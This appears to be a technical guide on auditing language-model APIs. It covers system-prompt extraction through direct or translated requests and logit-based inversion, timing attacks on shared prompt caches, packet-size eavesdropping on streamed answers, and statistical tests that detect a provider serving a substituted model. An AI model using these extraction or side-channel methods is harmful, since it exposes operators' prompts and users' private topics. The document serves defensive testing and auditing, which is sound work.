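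Operators often treat the system prompt as confidential, but the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the user's message. The model does not strictly separate the two, so a user can ask it to repeat or translate its instructions. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which simple text requests reliably extracted system prompts, including those of commercial services.

The model's answers can also reveal its system prompt without quoting it, because the prompt changes the probability of every possible next token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how an attacker can reconstruct a hidden prompt from log-probabilities. At each step, the attacker needs log-probabilities for only as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension, not the whole vocabulary, because the logits lie in a space of that dimension. If the API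 returns only the top token's log-probability, a user may still be able to obtain the others with logit bias.

To test whether an API reveals its system prompt, the operator puts a unique, harmless phrase in a copy of the prompt. The reviewer then asks for the instructions directly, in other languages, as a summary and over several turns. Searching the answers for the phrase finds exact copies, but a person or another model also has to compare the answers with the real prompt to find paraphrases and identify any plausible instructions the model invented. The report should give the share of attempts that revealed exact text separately from the share that revealed only its meaning.

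Telling the model to keep its prompt secret is a weak defence, because a user's message can override that instruction. An output filter can catch exact copies but may miss translations. It is safest to assume that users will eventually read the prompt, and to keep passwords, keys and customer data out of it. Ordinary software should enforce access rules, because knowing the rules then does not help anyone break them.

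### Timing and shared prompt caches

Services often save the intermediate calculations for a prompt in a cache. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses them and produces its first token sooner. When customers share a cache, a fast first token can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, developed a test that an operator can repeat with two accounts:

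1. The first account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters.
2. The second account sends a prompt with the same first 95% and measures the time to the first token.
3. The second account also times a completely new random prompt.
4. The tester collects 250 timings of each kind, in random order, and compares them.

The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two sets of timings:

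D = largest value over t of [share of matching prompts answered by time t − share of new prompts answered by time t]

If the API answers 80% of matching prompts but only 20% of new ones within 0.3 seconds, the gap at that point is 0.6. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only when chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most about $8.

Researchers tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024 and found caching at eight. Seven shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI's shared cache was for a model that turns text into lists of numbers. Its chat model shared a cache only within each organisation, as did Anthropic's. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI stopped sharing its cache among all customers.

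An API may use a cache even if a timing test doesn't detect one. DeepSeek's API reported reusing cached tokens, but Gu and colleagues found no measurable difference in speed. For two of the services that shared caches, they had to send the first prompt 25 times to detect the sharing, possibly because requests went to different servers. A reviewer who sends that prompt only once could miss a shared cache.

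Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can learn from a shared cache. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct another user's prompt in practice, because one wrong token ruins the match and the cache also stores every guess. Zhou and colleagues describe PromptPeek, an attack that reconstructed prompts token by token by exploiting shared caches in serving programs such as vLLM. A realistic danger between these two cases is a prompt that follows a known form with one private field, where the attacker has only a few possibilities to try.

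### When a gateway removes the separation

Even if a provider gives each customer a separate cache, a gateway's users can still end up sharing one. OpenRouter, for example, forwards requests to many providers, by default through its own account with each, so its users all count as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model at each of three providers in late 2025.

| Provider | Direct access | Through OpenRouter's account | Through OpenRouter with the user's own key |
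|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Reported cached tokens from other users' prompts (100% hit rate) | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Replied measurably faster to matching prompts | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Reported cached tokens in 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

The OpenAI result falls well short of Fahey's criterion, which required cached tokens in more than half of requests. It is still evidence of sharing, because thousands of random letters would not match another user's prompt by chance. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report, but the paper describes no fix. A client who uses a gateway should repeat the test through that gateway and, if the test shows sharing, use its own provider keys.

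The simplest defence is a separate cache for each user. An operator can also add a cache salt, an extra value that the server includes when it looks for a match, so that only requests with the same salt share saved work. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep most of the speed benefit, because different users rarely send prompts that begin with the same long text. However, *Mirage* (2026) argues that public templates and shared system prompts are the traffic that caching speeds up. This objection is strongest for an application that puts the same long system prompt before every user's message. Its operator could share the cache for the system prompt alone and separate everything after it.

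### Packet sizes in streamed answers

Someone who watches a user's network connection may learn what the user asked about without breaking the encryption. Most chat services stream their answers, sending a token or a few tokens at a time. The usual encryption hides the text but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

A streamed answer leaves a visible sequence of sizes and delays. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that used packet lengths to reconstruct 29% of the answers from commercial assistants and to infer the topic of 55%.

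In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question on this topic, sent each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested 28 models and held back 20 versions to check that the classifiers had not just learned particular wordings.

Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the average precision over all levels of recall. According to the paper's text, 17 models scored above 98%, but its table shows only 12 above that level. The lowest score was 71.2%, for Amazon Nova Lite. Target questions made up 46% of the collected data, so these scores do not show how well the attack would work when the topic is rare.

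McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes, and several did not reply. OpenAI and Azure now add a field of random length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral does something similar (Microsoft, 2025).

On Azure's version of GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, but it is judging its own defence, and the score is still high. Padding hides sizes but not delays. Sending tokens in groups of five or more worked well for most of the models tested, but it lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Adding fake packets had a similar effect on that model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

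An operator can record the encrypted traffic from its own test accounts and train a classifier to detect a sensitive topic from it. The operator should test the classifier on new wordings and a large set of unrelated questions, and report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, with padding on and off. For the most sensitive uses, the client can turn streaming off, so an observer sees only the total size and time.

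### How much a clean test proves

Many of these tests will find nothing, and the number of attempts determines how much that is worth. If each attempt has a probability p of causing a leak, the probability of seeing no leaks in n independent attempts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Attempts without a leak | Highest leak rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
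|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% |

If 3,000 attempts produce no leaks, the leak rate is probably below about 0.1%. Each day, a service that answers a million similar requests could still leak up to 1,000 times.

The formula assumes independent attempts. If the 3,000 prompts were 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions, and the API treated all rewordings of a question alike, the test would have only 30 independent attempts and the limit would be 9.5%. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every leak. If the search for leaked text finds only 80% of leaks, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%.

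The same calculation can be used to check claims of a perfect attack. McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of target conversations with 100% precision, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic. But they had at most 11,716 unrelated conversations to test on. Even with no false alarms in that sample, the false-positive rate could be as high as 0.026%, or about 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 unrelated conversations. With a recall of 20%, the precision could then be as low as 7%. Microsoft also warns that these figures are projections.

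The most important limit is that the result applies only to the kind of prompts tested, and an attacker can choose others. Suppose ordinary prompts make a model reveal training text once in 10,000 attempts. A test with 3,000 of them would produce no leaks about 74% of the time. If an attacker's prompts raised the rate 150-fold, as in the attack on ChatGPT, 3,000 attempts would produce about 45 leaks.

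The reviewer should therefore run two tests and report them separately. The first uses a random sample of realistic requests to estimate leakage in ordinary use, and the formula gives the upper limit. In the second, a skilled tester adapts each attempt to the previous answers, so the attempts are not independent and the formula does not apply. If the second test finds nothing, the report can give only the methods tried, the time spent and the number of requests. After fixing a leak, the operator needs new prompts for the retest, because a filter may block only the old ones.

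## Checking that an API serves the model it names

When a company runs a model on its own servers, a reviewer can check the weights with hashes and signatures. An API customer receives only answers and a model name that the provider fills in. The provider may save money by serving a cheaper model. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026, output from Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million tokens, while output from the small model Qwen3.5-9B cost $0.10. A reseller that charged for Claude and served Qwen would keep almost the whole price.

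Most changes are less drastic. A provider may quantize the weights to save memory, fine-tune the model, add a hidden system prompt or watermark the answers so that it can recognise them later. It may have good reasons, but customers can't allow for a change they don't know about. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine providers of Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed changes that would affect the answers.

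The name a model gives when asked is weak evidence for or against substitution. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a genuine DeepSeek model gave its name as ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A system prompt could also make every substitute in the study give the name of the model the customer had ordered.

### Comparing the suspect with a reference

A better check is to compare answers from the API under review with answers from a trusted reference. The reviewer can run the published weights if the model is open, or use the developer's official API if it is closed. The reviewer sends both the same prompts with the same settings, including the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

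Two samples of answers from the same model will differ by chance, so the reviewer needs a measure of difference and a threshold for it. The reviewer sets the threshold before collecting any answers, by deciding how often the test may wrongly flag a service that serves the model it names.

Suppose the reference answers 90% of a set of difficult questions correctly. The reviewer puts 40 of them to the suspect, which gets 28 right. The same model would get about 36 right on average, and its probability of getting 28 or fewer is:

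Pr(X ≤ 28) = Σ from x = 0 to 28 of C(40, x) × 0.9ˣ × 0.1⁴⁰⁻ˣ ≈ 0.0004

C(40, x) is the number of ways to choose which x questions the model gets right. With a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the threshold is 30 correct answers, so a score of 28 clearly fails. An honest service would score 28 or lower with probability 0.0004. This is not the probability that this service is honest, which also depends on the base rate of honest services.

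The calculation treats the 90% as exact, but the reviewer estimated it from a sample. If the reference got 180 of 200 questions right, its true error rate could be as high as 16% at the 99% confidence level. An honest service with that error rate would get 28 or fewer right about 1.9% of the time, so the result would no longer justify an alarm at a 1% threshold. Asking either the reference or the suspect more questions would improve the test.

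### Model Equality Testing

Counting correct answers ignores most of the text. Gao and colleagues compare whole answers, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It measures whether answers from the same source resemble one another more than they resemble answers from the other source:

MMD = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the suspect − 2 × average similarity between them

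In symbols:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, z and z′ are two of the suspect's answers to it, and E means the average. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple k that counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

Suppose the reference completes a sentence with "the old bridge closed" and "the old bridge fell", while the suspect returns "a small bridge fell" and "a small boat sank". The reference's two completions have the same word in three of four positions (0.75), and the suspect's in two (0.5). Comparing each reference completion with each suspect completion gives an average match of 0.1875. The MMD is 0.75 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.1875 = 0.875. If both sources were the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be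 close to zero.

To find out how large an MMD can arise by chance, the reviewer mixes all the answers, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD. The reviewer does this 1,000 times and counts how often the result is at least as high as the real MMD. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the suspect API fails if this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles.

Gao and colleagues tested this with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. The test's median power, the share of real differences it detects, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions. It detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference that would matter to few customers. For models with different tokenizers, the researchers had to compare characters instead of tokens. This version of the test detected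 every swap between unrelated models but only about 75% of swaps between some Llama models.

### The rank-based uniformity test

A reviewer who can run the reference model locally can use its probabilities as well as its text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to measure how typical each of the suspect API's answers would be for the reference model.

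1. The reviewer sends a prompt to the suspect once and to the local reference many times, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025).
2. At each token of an answer, the reference model ranks every possible next token by probability. The answer's score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens it contains, so an answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score.
3. The reviewer calculates the share of reference answers that score lower than the suspect's answer, breaking ties at random. This share is r.
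4. The reviewer repeats this for other prompts and checks whether the r values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the models are the same, the suspect's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference answers, and the r values should be uniform. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1 ÷ (12n) + Σ over i of [(2i − 1) ÷ (2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value of r. Four evenly spread values (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the minimum, 0.02. Four values bunched near the top (0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95) give 0.78, which suggests the suspect keeps choosing words the reference would rarely use.

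Zhu and colleagues report that their method had higher statistical power than the MMD test in every setting they tried, using the same number of API queries. The settings included a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9B, a hidden prompt that weakened the model's safety rules, a fine-tuned version of the model and a different model altogether. The method needs only one API answer per prompt and works with ordinary user questions, but the reviewer must have the model's weights and a machine that can run them, which rules out closed models such as Claude.

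### Single-token fingerprints

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each favors different answers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected one-word answers to ten simple requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100 or flipping a coin, in four languages. The answer frequencies form the model's fingerprint.

To compare two sets of frequencies, p and q, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

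JSD = H(m) − ½[H(p) + H(q)]

H is entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that Microsoft's backdoor scanner uses, and m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 when the two models' answer frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If the reference model returns "heads" 90% of the time and the suspect returns it 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.15. The reviewer averages the divergence over all requests.

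With about 120 queries, the test had an equal error rate of 10.6%, meaning that it wrongly rejected 10.6% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 10.6% of impostors. Using five times as many requests and languages reduced the rate to 7.3%. An audit with 120 queries is therefore useful for deciding what to investigate but too unreliable to support an accusation. Collecting the full data cost $0.21 per model.

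The test also requires the reviewer to turn off any hidden reasoning before the answer. Bruckner excluded models that always reason, so a reviewer may not be able to use the test on some of the newest models.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF), a method by Fang and colleagues, identifies a model using questions to which it repeatedly gives the same answer while other models answer differently. These questions fall between common facts, which most models know, and very obscure ones, about which few give a stable answer. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gave 126 °C as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The answers need not be correct, because a mistake that only one model repeats is just as useful for identifying it.

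KBF first has the official model propose facts from 15 subjects, including chemistry, astronomy and programming. It asks about each fact several times and keeps the questions that get a consistent answer. It usually also discards questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way, since these would not expose a cheap substitute. The reviewer puts the remaining questions to the official model again to measure how often its answers differ from the earlier ones.

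The final step is the binomial test from the worked example, applied to disagreements with the reference instead of errors. KBF replaces the measured disagreement rate with its 99% upper limit, which makes false alarms less likely when the reference is erratic.

Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the served model was cheaper than the advertised one or in the same price range, and it flagged none of the 16 genuine models. It missed 13 of 85 swaps to a more expensive model, though few customers would object to those. A second round in September 2026 produced no false alarms among 28 models. With 44 clean results in total, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6.6% at the 95% confidence level.

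KBF did not flag any of nine quantized versions of two models. Fang and colleagues count this as robustness, because many honest providers quantize. But a customer whose contract specifies full precision needs to detect quantization, so an equality test would be a better choice for them.

| Test | Access needed | Queries to the suspect | Reported cost | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from the suspect and a reference | 200–250 answers | Under $1 per audit | Different models, quantization, watermarks, fine-tuning |
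| Rank-based uniformity test | Text from the suspect, weights of the reference | One per prompt | API calls plus local computing | Different models, quantization, hidden prompts, fine-tuning |
| Single-token fingerprint | Text from both, with reasoning turned off | About 120 for a basic audit | $0.21 per model for the full data | Different models |
| KBF | Text from both | 105–681 questions, ten per request | Up to $0.67 per audit, plus about $1 on average to prepare each flagship model | Different models, especially cheaper ones |

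### Results from commercial services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that offered four Llama models. Eleven gave answers inconsistent with Meta's published weights, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four from Amazon Bedrock. The test had a 1% false-alarm rate, so chance alone would produce fewer than one such result among 31 endpoints on average. Co-author Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider knew about the research before publication.

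KBF's 2026 audit covered resellers, which are harder to hold to account than large cloud companies. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain at most one or two of these. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, but on one platform 47.9% of answers sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference, compared with 4.3% in a repeat test of the genuine model. Across all 11 platforms, KBF flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, ten of which were advertised as serving Claude models.

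Seven platforms each sold the same Claude models at two prices. KBF flagged the cheaper version of Opus on five of them and the more expensive version on one. An ordinary technical difference between a reseller and the official API should affect both versions, so this pattern is hard to explain unless the resellers serve something different at each price.

In their March 2026 reseller study, Zhang and colleagues fingerprinted 24 endpoints with LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to a few fixed questions, and 11 failed. When Fang and colleagues adapted LLMmap for a comparison, it rejected 5 of 16 genuine models. At that rate, seven or eight of the 24 endpoints would fail even if all of them served the correct model. Zhang and colleagues trained their own fingerprint database, so their error rate may differ, but 11 of 24 is still an uncertain estimate of how many endpoints served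 another model.

The study's evidence about the sellers is easier to interpret. Of the 17 reseller services it identified, 15 belonged to anonymous individuals, and four had closed by the time of writing. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. A customer who proves a substitution may therefore have nobody to claim a refund from, and a scientist may have published results about the wrong model.

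### Why a mismatch does not prove fraud

All these tests detect differences in answers, which a provider can cause without changing the model. Gao and colleagues found that one Perplexity endpoint's answers differed from those of the genuine Llama-3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. However, the endpoint's answers were also unusually similar to one another, which a lower temperature would explain.

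Fang and colleagues measured how much settings affect the tests' results by giving five genuine models different system prompts and temperatures and, in some cases, adding retrieved documents to the prompt. The MMD test, which assumes identical settings, flagged 29 of 30 trials. It correctly detected that the answers differed, but no model had been substituted. KBF flagged none.

Hardware, numerical precision and serving software also affect answers. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and ten pairs differed more than two different models usually do. Updates also change answers. When Fang and colleagues retested GLM-5 after about six months, its disagreement rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, so a reviewer with an old reference could have accused an honest reseller of substituting another model.

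After a failed test, the reviewer should therefore:

- collect a new reference sample on the same day and confirm that the official service passes its own test;
- repeat the audit with new questions that nobody has published;
- ask the provider for its temperature, system prompt, numerical precision and recent updates, then run the reference with the same settings;
- ask which company supplied the model and whether its logs or invoices confirm this.

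If the difference remains and a fingerprint matches a particular cheaper model, substitution is the most likely explanation. Even then, a reseller may not have known, because its supplier could have made the switch.

### Mixed routing

A provider can also send some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a substitute. This dilutes the difference the test is looking for:

average difference = share of requests sent to the substitute × difference after a full switch

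In the worked example, suppose the substitute answers 60% of the questions correctly and receives 20% of the requests. The service would then get 84% right instead of 90%. At the 1% threshold, a test with 40 questions would detect the substitution about 10% of the time, and one with 400 questions almost 90% of the time.

To estimate from a low score how much traffic the provider diverted, the reviewer must assume which substitute it used. The suspect's 70% could come from sending every request to a model that scores 70%, or from sending two-thirds of requests to one that scores 60%.

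Fang and colleagues simulated mixed routing by replaying stored answers. With two rounds of questions, KBF reached 95% recall once much cheaper substitutes received 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. Substitutes of similar quality had to receive 22% to 55% of requests for the same recall.

These figures assume that the provider chooses at random which requests to send to a substitute model. If it can recognise test questions, it can send those to the genuine model. Tian trained a simple text classifier that flagged 98% of test questions of several common types and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests. The classifier recognised none of the KBF-style questions until it had seen an example, and then it recognised 40%. Reviewers should therefore keep their questions private, replace them regularly and mix them into normal traffic.

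### Switches during a conversation

Later turns in a conversation use more input tokens because the client resends the whole history with every message. A provider that switches models partway through therefore saves a disproportionate share of the bill. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the input tokens, and switching after the fourth turn saved 52–61% of the bill.

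Switching models partway through a conversation also makes the substitute harder to recognise, because a model tends to imitate the style of the earlier answers. A text classifier detected DeepSeek in place of Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% of the time when Sonnet had written the first four turns. When the substitute was Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

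Long conversations cause false alarms too. Earlier messages change a genuine model's answers, so they no longer match reference answers collected in new conversations. When Tian used such a reference, the MMD test wrongly rejected each of nine genuine models in 55–100% of repetitions. A test based on random numbers wrongly flagged Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations.

In Tian's solution, LINEUP, the reviewer sends the full conversation to the official model four times at each turn under test, so the reference answers have the same history as the suspect's reply. The reviewer then ranks the reply among the four answers by how much each resembles the advertised model. An honest reply has a one-in-five chance of ranking last, so a single turn is weak evidence, but the chance of ranking last four times in a row is 0.16%. In practice, LINEUP combines the ranks from several turns, whether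 or not they are all last. With four turns, it detected 81% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. The 16 reference answers cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet.

### Trusted hardware

A provider can also train a cheaper model to imitate a known fingerprint, so testing answers alone cannot prove which model produced them. Stronger evidence has to come from the machine that runs the model.

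Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the hashes with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified, producing a statement called an attestation. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the isolated area, because otherwise the provider could show a genuine attestation and send the requests to another machine.

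Attestation would detect quantized weights, a small amount of fine-tuning and mixed routing, all of which tests of the API's answers can miss. It depends on the chip having no exploitable flaw and on someone publishing the right hashes. Anyone can calculate the hashes for an open model. For a closed model, the customer must trust the developer's hashes and learns only that the service is running the file the developer approved, which could still contain a backdoor.

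The main obstacle is that the provider has to adopt the technology, and a dishonest reseller has no reason to. Cryptographic proofs of each calculation would remove the need to trust the chip, but they also require the provider's cooperation and have been far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights, about a hundredth the size of a small chat model.

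*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for providers that will cooperate but won't open their servers to an auditor. The auditor prepares a secret watermark for each model, which the provider adds to the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside their answers. The auditor can then check the summaries for the watermark. However, the watermark identifies only the source of the summary, so a provider could generate the summary with the right model and the answer with a cheaper one.

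A customer with enough bargaining power can make attestation a condition of the contract. Others can ask for a written statement of the model version and numerical precision, and for notice of any change. Buying directly from the developer prevents a reseller from substituting another model, but the developer could still update the model without telling customers. Regularly rerunning the same prompts with the same settings and comparing the answers with stored ones can reveal such updates.
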